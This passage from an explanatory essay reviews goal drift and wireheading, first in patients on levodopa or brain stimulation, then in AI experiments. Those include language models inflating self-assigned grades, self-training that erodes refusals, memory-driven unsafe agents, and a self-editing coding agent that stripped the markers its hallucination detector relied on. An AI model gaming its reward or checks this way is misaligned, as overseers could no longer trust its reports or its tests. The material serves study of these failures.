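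Patients with the syndrome tend to resist attempts to end it. The diagnostic criteria include hoarding the drug and refusing to reduce the dose, along with fights, lost friends and lost jobs. A patient who cuts down becomes depressed, irritable and anxious, and another dose relieves this. It therefore isn't clear that these patients have acquired a new final goal. They might still agree that their old life was better and refuse to go back only because the first weeks would be so unpleasant, whereas the doctor at her panel has no wish to go back.

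#### Getting out again

The obvious treatment is to lower the dose, but patients resist and attempts often fail. Doctors can't simply stop the drug either. They have to prevent overuse while still controlling the symptoms of a disease that makes it hard to move (Bakshsingh and Sequeira, 2024, *The Overtreatment Trap*).

Having somebody else control the drug supply helps. Costa and Cerame (2022), in *Dopamine dysregulation syndrome after prescription of dopamine agonists*, report on a 65-year-old woman who had raised her levodopa to three times the recommended dose and become psychotic. She spent two months in a psychiatric unit, where her doctors took her off the drug, and the psychotic symptoms ended. They don't say in their summary whether she still wanted levodopa.

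Another treatment is deep brain stimulation. Electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus, a small brain structure involved in movement, can ease the motor symptoms, so patients need less medication. *Deep Brain Stimulation for Addictive Disorders* says this may also reduce compulsive use of the drugs. Results for gambling, which the same drugs often cause, are mixed. In studies that *Emerging Interventions in Behavioral Addictions* reviews, two patients stopped gambling completely within one or two months of starting stimulation and sharply cutting their medication. In another group, six patients stopped, but two of them developed mania after the surgery and gambled more, and three relapsed temporarily when they became depressed. Other patients began gambling only after the operation.

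The two patients who stopped within months are relevant to the worry about attractors because they seem to have lost an acquired desire soon after its cause went away. Unlike Gandhi's pills, which are permanent, levodopa wears off within hours. The habits it creates last longer, but evidently they can fade too. Someone who edited their brain's structure directly might not have that protection.

### Predicting what one will want

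Before a first edit or a first dose, a cautious person would try to predict what they will want afterward. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) reports six studies, with more than 19,000 participants, of how well people predict ordinary changes in themselves. Some participants described themselves as they had been ten years earlier, and others as they expected to be ten years later. The researchers then compared predicted and remembered changes over the same decade of life, for example by comparing the changes 30-year-olds predicted with those 40-year-olds remembered.

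In the study of values, 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 rated how important ten things, such as success, security and hedonism, were to them. They came from the website of a French television show, and 82% were women. At every age, people expected their values to change less than people ten years older remembered theirs changing. The standardized effect was −0.46, which means that the average predicted change was roughly nine-tenths of a standard deviation smaller than the average remembered change, if the two groups were about the same size. For personality, the effect was −0.14 and the gap was about three-tenths of a standard deviation. The gap in values was smaller among people over 50, but still there.

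People may remember more change than really happened. For personality, Quoidbach and colleagues checked this against a survey that tested 3,808 Americans twice, about ten years apart. On a measure where a higher number means less change, the Americans' real change scored 0.52, while remembered change in the new study scored 0.51 and predicted change scored 0.65. So people seemed to remember about the right amount of change but predict too little. However, the psychology writer Christian Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, points out that the American survey used a different questionnaire, and that nobody made a comparable check for values.

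#### The missing direction

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg found a more serious flaw. *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (Psychological Statistics, 2013) explains it with an example. Suppose you score 50 out of 100 on extraversion. You expect your score to change by 15 points over the next ten years, but you don't know in which direction. Your best single guess is therefore 50, halfway between 35 and 65. The researchers then record that you predicted no change, although you expected a change of 15 points.

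If *c* is your score now and *X* your score in ten years, the two groups supply different quantities:

Predicted change = | E[*X*] − *c* |

Remembered change = E[ | *X* − *c* | ]

Here E is the average over possible outcomes. The first quantity is never larger than the second, and it is smaller whenever the score might either rise or fall. The surveys could therefore find a gap even if everyone understood their future perfectly. Commenters on Ellenberg's blog reanalyzed the data where this was possible, and the illusion largely disappeared. Psychological Statistics concludes that any real effect is probably much smaller than it first seemed.

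The same problem affects a study that asked people whether their favorite food, music, vacation and hobby, and their best friend, would be the same in ten years. David Berreby, summarizing Ellenberg, notes that someone can expect to change a lot and still, without contradiction, answer that each of the five will stay the same. If each has a 40% chance of changing, "the same" is the better guess for each one, yet there is a 92% chance that at least one will change.

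One of the studies avoids the flaw by asking 1,163 people how much they had changed as a person over the past ten years and would change over the next ten, without asking in what direction. They still expected less change than older people remembered. This is the best evidence that the illusion exists, but it depends on memory and doesn't measure change in values specifically.

#### Following the same people

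Researchers who follow people over time can compare their predictions with what later happens. Harris and Busseri (2019) did this with 2,390 American adults in *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?* and found that most either predicted their future satisfaction accurately or expected too much change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) reached the opposite conclusion from the same survey in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*. They argued that Harris and Busseri had looked at averages, which can stay steady while individuals' satisfaction rises and falls. When they measured how much each person's satisfaction changed in either direction, it changed more than people had predicted. Busseri and Harris (2020) defended their original finding in a reply, *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’*.

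The elevator argument is right about averages, but the new analysis seems open to Ellenberg's objection. A woman who thinks she is equally likely to become 2 points happier or 2 points less happy will sensibly predict no change, then move 2 points either way. Life satisfaction is also a poor stand-in for values, since people can become much less satisfied while still wanting what they wanted before. The illusion may not be universal. *We think we've changed more in the past than we will change* (Young, 2021) describes a study by Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura in which Americans seemed more prone to it than Japanese people.

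Ellenberg's objection offers little comfort to someone about to edit their mind, because he defends people's arithmetic by assuming that they don't know which way they will change. To refuse the first pill, Gandhi has to know that it will make him more willing to take the second. If he knows only that the pill will change him, he can't tell whether to fear it.

### From a few patients to everyone else

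Unlike surveys, the case reports don't cover a known number of people, so any rate calculated from them is doubtful. For example, Christen and Müller (2017), in *The Clinical and Ethical Practice of Neuromodulation*, say that more than 130,000 people had received deep brain stimulation over the previous 30 years. If ten of them had become compulsive users, the rate would be less than one in 10,000.

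The fraction would be nearly meaningless, because most of those people had electrodes placed to treat movement disorders and had no particular reason to turn up the current. Even in psychiatric patients, about two-thirds of the contacts on an electrode have no noticeable effect on mood, according to *Deep brain stimulation programming for intractable obsessive–compulsive disorder*, and side effects limit how far anyone can raise the current. The relevant group is people who find the current rewarding and can have as much as they like, and nobody seems to have counted them. *Elevated Mood States in Patients With Parkinson's Disease*, a review of 82 patients' records, provides the closest figure. Stimulation caused an unusually elevated mood in nine patients (11%), but this isn't the same as craving stimulation.

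Doctors are also more likely to write up a case like the woman with a sore on her finger than one in which a patient turns the dial to a comfortable level and goes back to work. But patients may hide a compulsion out of shame, or disappear like the man who wanted to be a little happier. Either bias could be large, and we can't tell from the reports which is larger.

Every patient was also ill before the stimulation or extra medication began. The woman with the thalamic electrode was in severe pain, B-19 was suicidal, and Parkinson's disease damages the dopamine system itself. A healthy person who enjoys their work and friends has more to give up and less misery to escape, so they might well use the button less. But the woman overused her stimulator for at least two years, even though she knew what it was doing to her and had a family who could take it away.

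## Experiments with AI systems that grade, train or rewrite themselves

Researchers can copy an AI system, let one copy change, and test both copies on the same questions. Nobody could make this comparison for the woman with the thalamic electrode, because that would have meant restoring her old brain and rerunning the two years without the dial. The AI results are more exact than any from patients, but the experiments often measure something other than a goal, such as a test score or how often the system refuses dangerous requests.

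These systems have several parts that can change. A language model's behavior depends mainly on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that usually stay fixed while people use the model. Developers turn a model into an agent by adding ordinary software, which typically includes a memory for notes, tools the model can run, and a workflow that sets the order of its steps. The text of the current conversation also affects what the model does next, but only until the conversation ends.

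Changes to weights, memory, tools or workflow count as self-modification if they result from the system's own activity and carry over to later tasks. A shift within one conversation doesn't count, because the next conversation starts from the same model. Memory is the borderline case because it is just text, like a conversation, but the agent keeps it and reads it again.

In the experiments that change a model's weights, the model only partly modifies itself. It supplies grades or training text, but researchers choose the method and start each round without asking for the model's approval. The experiments therefore can't test the assumption behind Murder-Gandhi that each version of an agent approves the next edit by its current standards, but they can show whether repeated changes tend to go in one direction.

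### A model that sets its own reward

Developers increasingly use models' judgments of their own answers in training. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) tests what happens when the grade a model gives its own answer becomes its reward.

They begin with a formal condition. The intended reward depends on the true state of the world, while the implemented reward depends only on what the agent observes. An ordinary action can raise the implemented reward only by changing the world, whereas a wireheading action raises it directly. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the wireheading action is always available and always yields 1, and that no ordinary action yields more than *r* on average, where *r* is less than 1. With a discount factor γ, the totals are:

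Always wirehead: 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

Do the task once, then whatever is best: at most *r* + γ/(1 − γ)

The first total is larger by at least 1 − *r*. If the agent could earn 0.8 by honest work and γ is 0.9, it compares 10 with at most 9.8. The comparison is the same at every step, so the agent never has a reason to go back to work. (The total of 1/(1 − γ) is also what the hedonistic agent gets by installing a utility function that always returns 1.)

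The result follows almost directly from the assumptions that cheating is always possible, always works and carries no penalty. It also shows only which policy is best, not that training would find it, so the experiment is more informative than the proof.

Africa and Ting trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing news articles in one sentence. For the summaries, "accuracy" meant a ROUGE score, which measures overlap in wording with a reference summary. Training ran for 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. After each answer, the training program compared the reward with a running average of recent rewards and made answers that beat the average more likely.

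The training had three versions. In the control, the model only answered. In the other two, it answered and then graded itself, but the grade set the reward in only one. Both used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from that.

| Version | What sets the reward | Average grade minus accuracy, summaries | Average grade minus accuracy, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The true score | No self-grade | No self-grade |
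| Honest | The true score | About 0.55 | Near zero or negative |
| Selfgrade | The model's own grade | About 0.92 | About 0.20 for film reviews, and also inflated for arithmetic |

When Llama's grades for its own summaries determined its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control version, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Mistral also inflated its grades but still got 75% of the arithmetic right.

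For summaries, control over the reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the 0.92, since the other 0.55 appeared even when the grade had no effect. Some of that 0.55 may come from the measure, because two good one-sentence summaries of the same article can share few words. A decent summary might therefore score only 0.2, and a model that graded it 0.75 would look very overconfident.

Africa and Ting suggest that inflation was worst for summaries because a model that can't expect a high honest score has more to gain from a guaranteed one. The maximum grade of 1 would also produce this pattern, because a model that classifies 80% of the reviews correctly can't inflate its average by more than 0.20.

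The inflated grade is an attractor in the sense defined earlier. Once nearly every grade is 1, the running average is also close to 1, so no answer can score much above it and training has almost nothing left to reinforce. The researchers could presumably get the model out of this state by using the true score as the reward, but they did not try this, so the experiment does not show how hard the behavior is to reverse.

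The models learned to write a high score after their answers. Nothing in the Selfgrade version rewarded them for correct answers, so their low accuracy isn't evidence that they abandoned an earlier goal. A model that sought high grades in situations where training had never rewarded them would be evidence of a new goal. The models also differ from the man with the button, who arranged his own stimulation, because someone else had already connected their output to the reward.

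Africa and Ting also caution that a more capable model might understand that good grades influence whether its developers release it, and might inflate its grades even when the grades have no effect on its reward. Experiments on two small models can't test this possibility.

### Training on one's own output

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked for harm from self-improvement through each of the four lasting routes. To study changes to weights, they tested models from Absolute Zero, a project in which a single model invents programming problems, tries to solve them and learns from the results. Every model they tested gave fewer safe responses to harmful requests after this training. They also repeated the training themselves for 200 steps, checking every ten, and found that the share of safe responses fell gradually.

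The training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Shao and colleagues suspect that the safety training developers give a model before release is shallow, so further training on almost anything can erode it. They tried to repair one model with brief additional safety training, which raised its rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate.

Similar losses appeared in an agent that operates a computer and chooses its own practice tasks based on its recent failures. After self-training, it carried out harmful instructions that it had previously refused and clicked on phishing websites that it had previously avoided.

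Self-distillation, which trains a model to behave without a hint as it would with one, has produced a stranger result. A training program gives the model a request together with the hint and records the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. The program then adjusts the model to assign the same probabilities when the hint is missing. In the recursive version, the adjusted model provides the target probabilities for the next round.

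Such a process might compound a small influence. If the remark raised the odds of a certain answer by a fifth in every round, they would be about six times as high after ten rounds. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) used empty remarks such as "Excellent" and "I like Owls", along with 20 harmful requests that the models at first refused or answered safely. They then measured how often the models complied with 440 other harmful requests.

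| Training | Qwen3 14B | Phi-4 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 26% |
| Harmful requests with the remark "Excellent" | 97% | 94% |
| Harmful requests with comments from a friendly simulated user | Up to 64% | Not tested |
| Specially selected harmless requests with "Excellent" | 83% | 70% |

These figures come from the version in which the model learns from text it wrote when it could see the remark. When it learned from text written without the remark, the increases were generally smaller. The simulated user had instructions to accept refusals and not pressure the model to comply, and its early comments praised the model for refusing.

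Both remarks must have begun to act differently as the models changed. At the start, they either lowered the models' compliance or left it about the same, so repeating that initial effect should not have made the models less safe. The content of the remarks still mattered, because the remark "Do not help with my request" reduced compliance or kept it near its original level.

Training on some harmless requests made the models less safe, but training on randomly generated ones did not. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found the damaging requests with a search procedure that estimated which training step would push the model furthest toward unsafe answers. An ordinary developer might train on such a set by accident, but the experiment did not measure how likely that is.

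The researchers also took these percentages from the stage of each training run with the highest combined score on two tests of unsafe behavior, so a model that reached 97% did not necessarily stay there. A model can comply with a request without giving a dangerous answer. On the second test, which rates how harmful each answer is from 0 to 1, the models trained on harmless requests averaged only 0.24 and 0.21.

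Even so, the models' safety behavior changed greatly, while they could still do mathematics and follow instructions. The result is therefore more like an attractor that leaves models competent than one that disables them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also found that the effect was more severe in larger models, across sizes from 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights.

It is much less clear that any goal changed. A model that starts answering dangerous questions has lost a restraint, but it hasn't necessarily started wanting to hurt anyone. Similarly, the doctor who turned down her guilt at her control panel didn't start wanting her patients to suffer, though she did become easier to push toward wanting that. Nobody has tested whether these models also become easier to push toward harmful goals. The available measures don't help much. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "Goal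 Drift Index", but it scores changes in the meaning, wording and layout of a model's answers, all of which can change while the model's goal stays the same.

The experiments provide some evidence of drift in one direction. In both, a safe model retrained on its own material refused less often, although nobody was trying to teach it that. The tendency to refuse dangerous requests seems to weaken unless it is maintained. Goals that a model has learned more deeply might be harder to change.

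### Memory, workflow and tools

An agent can also become less safe while its weights stay fixed. Shao and colleagues had a programming agent, built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B, work through software problems for three rounds and write down strategies that helped. They then gave it harmful programming requests. The agent refused 99.4% of them with an empty memory, but only 54.4% when it could see its notes. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

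The notes came from ordinary software work, so the agent presumably learned from them to get on with the job. Telling the agent that its memories were only for reference, and that it had to decide for itself, raised the refusal rate to 66.9%. Deleting the notes would restore the rate to 99.4%, the figure for the same model without them, whereas the doctor could not become their earlier self again by reading an old diary.

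Memory can also change an agent's behavior abruptly. In another experiment, Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. It behaved safely until round 60, and then its safety collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. The pattern resembles that of the bounded-rational agent that works perfectly for 44 steps and then fails, but the cause here was one unlucky experience, not a flaw in the original plan.

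The refund agent may be the closest example of motivation drift in these experiments, but it might equally have aimed for good ratings from the start and just found an easier way to get them. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, showed the effect too. In 40 test cases with memories written by the researchers, they chose the action with the best past ratings over the one that served the user 71.8% of the time on average, and never did so without a memory. In one case, an agent that had earned good ratings for reassuring patients told a person with a gunshot wound to take deep breaths. Because people wrote those memories, the test measures how much a model will trust a misleading record, not how often an agent will write one.

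Changing a system's workflow can also make it less safe. Shao and colleagues started with a workflow that asked a model for one answer and refused 36.3% of harmful programming requests. They then had a program revise the workflow over 20 rounds, scoring it only on ordinary programming problems. The highest-scoring version asked for three answers and added a step to select one, and it refused only 5.6% of the harmful requests.

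Much of that drop could come from choosing among three answers. A step that selects detailed answers will discard a refusal whenever there is an alternative, and if each answer had an independent 36.3% chance of being a refusal, all three would be refusals only 4.8% of the time (0.363³). In practice, a model tends to refuse the same requests each time, which would leave more refusals in place, so something else probably contributed. But the system around the model could become much more dangerous without any change in the model's own tendency to refuse.

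Agents can be careless when they build and reuse their own tools. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and invited the agent to build a tool, and the second was riskier and gave it a chance to reuse that tool. Across eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time, either because the tool was insecure or because they used it without the necessary checks. In a separate example, an agent built a tool to remove names and telephone numbers from customer records. It later used the tool on medical records and left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients.

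Agents were also bad at screening other people's code. When Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular software projects, even the most cautious model rejected the project only 7.28% of the time. An explicit instruction to check for safety raised this to 69%. Both experiments show that an agent that extends itself can take in faults without having a motive to do so. Neither is evidence of drift, because neither compares an agent with its earlier self.

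### An agent that rewrites its own code

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are rarely possible for real software. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their agent edits its own code, and they measure how well the new version solves a set of programming problems.

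The process starts with one simple agent, built from the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two tools. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favoring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the records of its own attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code, but the language model's weights stay fixed. If the modified agent still runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

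After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on the SWE-bench benchmark and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot. The agents had learned to view and edit parts of a file instead of replacing the whole file, to attempt a problem several times, and to have a model pick the best attempt. The improvements still helped when Zhang and colleagues replaced the underlying model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original code solved 19.0% of the problems and the evolved code solved 59.5%.

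Without self-editing, the original agent wrote all the changes and progress soon slowed, presumably because that agent did not get better at writing them. Removing the archive meant that each version could build only on the latest one, so a bad edit made later progress harder. Two of the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents, so rejecting every version that scored worse than its parent would have ruled out that route.

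The agent became better at programming, but it could not alter the tests or the rule for choosing which versions to develop. Lenat had similarly blocked Eurisko from changing its rules of judgment after it rewrote them. Zhang and colleagues monitored the agent's changes and found no sign of harmful or malicious behavior, but the scores that guided the process measured only programming.

The researchers did find an agent gaming its score in a separate run of 150 rounds, where they tried to stop the language model from claiming to have used a tool and making up the result. They had the system record special markers whenever it really used a tool, then searched the model's text for imitations of those markers. One version got a perfect score after only two edits because it had removed the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. This left the detector with nothing to find, but the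 fault remained. Another version scored 1.67 out of 2 through genuine improvements.

The outcome looks like wireheading, but the agent's motive is uncertain. The same edit also tidied the format of the agent's records, and the agent might have dropped the markers while reorganizing them. The process would have favored that version either way. As with Spiegelman's RNA, selection can produce cheating that no individual intended. Intent may still play a part, since Zhang and colleagues saw more gaming when the agents could read the code that checked them.

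The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one successor that judges an agent partly by how productive its descendants are, and another that rewrites its tools while working on a problem. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. This removes part of the protection that limited the Darwin Gödel Machine's changes. If the editable part came to include the tests themselves, the agent would be in the same position as Eurisko.

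### Drift within a conversation

Some of the clearest cases of goal drift come from systems that were not modified. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a simulated investment fund. Each agent started with one goal, such as maximizing profit or minimizing carbon emissions, and two groups of shares forced it to choose between the two goals. It then received emails and news articles that favored the other goal but contained no direct orders to pursue it.

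The drift score compares each agent with an undisturbed run. If the agent put 80% of its money into the right shares when left alone and 60% under pressure, it scored 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for a profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for a low-emissions goal. Firmly telling the agents to pursue only their assigned goal sharply reduced the drift.

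In a harder test, the agent pursued profit for a while as a means to reducing emissions, and then had to return to its main goal. GPT-4o mini had trouble returning after only 16 steps of pursuing profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned almost perfectly even after 64. Agents were worse at selling shares they no longer needed than at choosing what to buy next, so some of the measured drift was a failure to undo earlier purchases.

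Arike and colleagues tested whether the agents were losing track of distant instructions or copying their own earlier behavior. When they replaced the profit-seeking period with filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced the agent's earlier messages with random sentences, the drift scores rose with the number of such messages. These results favor copying, but an agent that imitates nonsense can't trade, and failing to trade is scored as drift. Most of the correlations weren't statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

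At the end of the test that combined a temporary goal with outside pressure, the researchers also asked the agents what goal they were pursuing. GPT-4o mini named the wrong goal in a large majority of runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. Asking this comes closer to measuring a goal than most of the experiments on weights do. But the agents may have just been imitating the earlier conversation when they answered, and the goal itself came from a sentence in their instructions.

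Newer models drift less, but some still pick up drift from another model. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test under pressure and found essentially no drift over 30 steps in any model except GPT-4o mini. They then had the other models take over from a GPT-4o mini that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction, even though the original instructions were still in their context. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the experiments.

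Several models stated the right goal but still scored badly. In the longest version of the test, they put new money into the right shares but didn't sell the wrong ones they had inherited. This is a failure of performance rather than goal drift, since the models still named the right goal and bought shares that served it. More explicit instructions to use the whole budget, including shares already held, fixed the problem in GPT-5-mini but helped the other models much less, if at all.

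The handover resembles a chain of successive selves, each guided by the record of what the previous one did. Starting a new conversation is enough to break the chain, because it removes the record and leaves the model exactly as it was before.

The same is true of the "spiritual bliss" attractor described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), the company's published account of that model's testing. When two copies of the model talked to each other without a task, their conversations tended to move toward questions about consciousness, then toward effusive gratitude and spiritual themes, and sometimes toward near silence. Each copy may have been answering the other's warmth with slightly more of its own. This fits the definition of an attractor state well, because many conversations reached this state and tended to stay in it. However, neither copy edited itself or the other,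 and the name "spiritual bliss" describes the text rather than a feeling.

### Building the next model

A shift that ends with the conversation could become permanent if developers trained the next model on the current model's output. Quintin Pope raises this concern in a research agenda on AI systems that improve other AI systems. He expects training data to pose a greater risk than new algorithms, because most of a model's behavior comes from its data and design changes have so far rarely favored one set of values over another.

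Pope imagines a model that cleans its successor's training data by removing passages that seem factually implausible. If the model is slightly biased against a group of people, it will discard favorable texts about them slightly more often than hostile ones. The successor learns from what is left and cleans the data again. Even if the bias stayed constant, favorable texts would become steadily rarer, like the care for humans in Baker's chain of successors. Pope worries that the bias would also grow, which would speed up the process.

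Words could change their meaning in the same way, which would be representation drift passed from one model to the next. People control models mainly through language, so such a model would be hard to instruct even if it faithfully followed instructions as it understood them. Pope gives the example of training that made models' final answers to mathematical problems more accurate but led to more mistakes in their written reasoning.

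He offers arguments and analogies but no experiment that follows a bias through several generations. One of his examples suggests that such losses can be avoided. Models that learn new tasks often forget old ones, but researchers at Meta preserved almost all of a model's earlier performance by mixing in 1% of the old training data. That result concerns skills, however. The self-distillation experiments are less encouraging about safety, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that mixing random harmless requests with the harmful ones did not protect their models.

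Models already do a good deal of the work on their successors. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision. The figure doesn't measure Claude's influence over the next model's goals. Claude could have a great deal of influence if it selected training examples or graded a successor's answers, but would have almost none if it only made training software run faster.

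Anthropic's own models also produced the ratings behind the 26% figure. Africa and Ting's small models overrated their own summaries even when they had nothing to gain from it, and judging who led a piece of research is at least as open to interpretation as judging a summary. Claude is far more capable than those models, and its ratings could be too high or too low. Having people independently rate a sample of the same work would help show how much the figure depends on the rater.

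## By whose standard a new goal is a loss, and what safeguards follow

Whether a change of goal is a loss depends on the goals the judge already holds. Nobody can check it the way they can check an AI system's rating of its own work, by looking at the work. The doctor with the control panel and her later self could agree on every fact about the clinic, including how many patients it turns away, and still disagree about whether she has lost anything.

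Asking the original doctor or the later one whether she changed for the better doesn't help much, because their answers are so predictable. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of an AI system that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 meters tall. When the system examines this goal, it keeps it, because having the goal leads to the giant cheesecakes it wants. Almost any goal would pass this test, so the later doctor's approval is poor evidence that the change was good. The original doctor's disapproval isn't much better evidence, since she would have objected to losing any final goal, good or bad.

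Some changes are easy to judge because the earlier and later selves both condemn them. In *Saving Machines From Themselves*, the philosopher Peter Suber (2002) imagines a machine that operates on itself to cure its migraines and ends up compelled to bring them on, though it still finds them unbearable. A loss of accuracy is also a defect by nearly any standard, because bad predictions hinder almost every goal. A change is hard to judge when the later self is competent and content but wants something else.

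### Consent, reflection and growth

One answer is to judge a new goal by the agent's original standard, as the realistic agents in the formal models do. The original self has some claim to this authority because no edit has influenced its judgment. But the same rule would hold a slaveholder to the views he had at twenty. Some people who once saw no reason to care about slaves came to think that slaves mattered, and that change would have been a loss by their original standard.

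Suber gives more weight to consent. He describes a machine that edits itself to satisfy one desire and acquires a second as a side effect. It then edits itself to satisfy the second and acquires a third. Suber calls this "desire surfing" and sees no reason why it should ever stop or avoid desires the machine once found abhorrent. If a new desire endangers other people, they may intervene to protect themselves. But if the machine has changed only itself and agreed to each step, Suber thinks there is much less basis for condemning the result. He points out that many sane adults have become something their younger selves would have deplored, and are happy about it.

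Suber counts only consent given before a step. If somebody made you vile and made you like it, your consent afterward would not excuse what they did. In a footnote, he says that consent may be invalid if the machine feels its new desire only because of amateur surgery on itself. This exception seems to invalidate most of the consent his rule would count, because he describes each new desire as a side effect of the previous edit. Gandhi agrees to every pill, but from the second pill onward, the earlier pills have partly shaped the man who agrees.

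The judge might instead be a part of the person. Suber borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between what people want and what they want to want. An alcoholic may want a drink and also want to lose that desire. A machine with the same conflict could stop without a struggle by running a file that removed the craving. But it wouldn't run the file if its desire to drink were stronger than its wish to stop, and it might delete that wish if the wish made it feel guilty. Self-editing therefore favors whichever desire is already stronger. The doctor weakened her own judge in this way when she reduced her sense of guilt.

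Another possible standard is what the person would endorse after long and careful reflection. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* objects that a mind can only reflect with the preferences it has. Natural selection shaped people to spread their genes, but people who reflect on this don't decide to spend their lives in sperm and egg donor clinics. They would rather love a few children, and they use that preference in deciding who to become. A mind that started with different preferences could reflect just as carefully and end up with different goals. For example, an AI system that had an urge to explore but no fondness for that urge might replace it with a calculation of how much each piece of information is worth.

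It therefore matters which doctor does the reflecting. The original doctor might decide that she should have hired help instead of editing her grief, while the later one might decide that she should have edited it sooner. Small accidents could matter too. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* describes several people who trace their personal philosophy to one thought on a particular day when they were about six, and who doubt that they would otherwise have had it. This is weak evidence, since they can't check how they would have turned out without that thought. The argument is also mainly about minds very unlike ours. The two doctors share a profession and most of their memories, so they would probably agree on much more than a doctor and a baker of giant cheesecakes would. Where they agreed, their verdict would be about as good as anyone could hope for.

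Some changes in goals may be growth. A commenter on *Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification* thinks drift can correct a mistaken value, and warns that removing all drift could "oversolve" alignment. In *Goals That Grow Back*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) gives himself as an example. At 18 he expected never to have children, because they would distract him from research. He now has five and still does research. But his final goal may not have changed. He had been wrong about how much children would interfere with his research, and his younger self might have accepted the correction if he had seen the evidence.

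When a final goal really changes, it seems reasonable to ask whether the same method would have worked equally well in the other direction. A pill could raise Gandhi's reluctance to murder as easily as lower it, so its effect is no evidence that the lower level is right. Hearing a slave describe being sold away from her children is different, because it's hard to imagine an equally truthful account that would make people care less about her. This test is far from perfect, since propaganda also works through words and can push people either way, but it gives the original self a reason to trust some changes that it can't yet approve.

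### A defense of wireheading

Wireheading is easy to condemn when a man starves while pressing his button. *Wireheading Done Right* (2016), an essay on the website Qualia Computing, tries to design a form that a person wouldn't regret. It distinguishes three kinds of euphoria. Fast euphoria is the excitement that comes from stimulants, exercise or expecting good news. Slow euphoria is the ease that comes from opioids, a massage or a hug. Spiritual euphoria involves a change in how someone sees the big picture, and people look for it in philosophy, meditation and psychedelic drugs.

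The author concedes that drugs fail because the brain adapts, so each dose does less and stopping brings on the opposite feeling. Electrodes seem to avoid this problem, but people who have them may neglect food, sleep and their children. The author also concedes that fast euphoria reinforces whatever a person happens to be doing, which is why someone on methamphetamine may repeat one task for tens of hours. Such euphoria can also shorten the future a person cares about. Someone who normally saves for retirement in 2059 may, on the drug, identify only with the self that exists for the next three to nine hours.

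A contented wirehead could also lose out to "pure replicators", agents that put everything they have into surviving and multiplying and don't care how anyone's experience feels, including their own. The author therefore wants wireheads to earn a living, and suggests that they could explore new states of consciousness and sell what they find.

The proposed design makes each kind of euphoria wear off and lead into another. Fast euphoria makes a person temporarily less responsive to it and more open to spiritual euphoria, which leads to slow euphoria, which restores the capacity for fast euphoria. Leona and Link, the essay's imaginary couple, wake up full of energy and work hard all morning. They spend the afternoon in strange creative states, relax completely at night, and start again the next day. Because no pleasure stays at full strength, they never feel compelled to stay in one state. Olds's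 rat with the septal electrode stopped after about 1,000 presses, no matter how long it had the lever. This shows that brain stimulation can lose its appeal, but not that one pleasure can be made to lead to another.

The couple can leave each state in the cycle, but they may not be able to leave the cycle itself, because a loop that repeats every 24 hours and draws people back into it is also an attractor. The author lists seven traits that a good wirehead should have, including the ability to exit attractors and never feeling worse than neutral. These two can conflict, because someone who wanted to give up the whole arrangement and feel ordinary sadness again would have to lose the second.

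The essay's evidence is much less developed than its design. The author analyzed mood reports from hundreds of thousands of social network users, who chose from 176 words for emotions, and estimated how often each emotion followed each of the others. The emotions fell into clusters in which people tended to stay, and feeling "hopeful" or "relieved" often came between a depressive cluster and a positive one. These data show which moods tend to follow which, but not what would happen if someone rewired the connections, which the author expects to require billions of dollars of research.

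If the design works, Leona and Link eat, keep their jobs and look after their friends, so the usual objections about starvation and neglect no longer apply. The remaining objections concern authorship and agency, which the author mentions but sets aside. If Link's sister died, he would presumably wake up the next morning full of energy. He would know that she was dead, because the author also wants wireheads to have an accurate picture of the world, but he couldn't feel bad about it.

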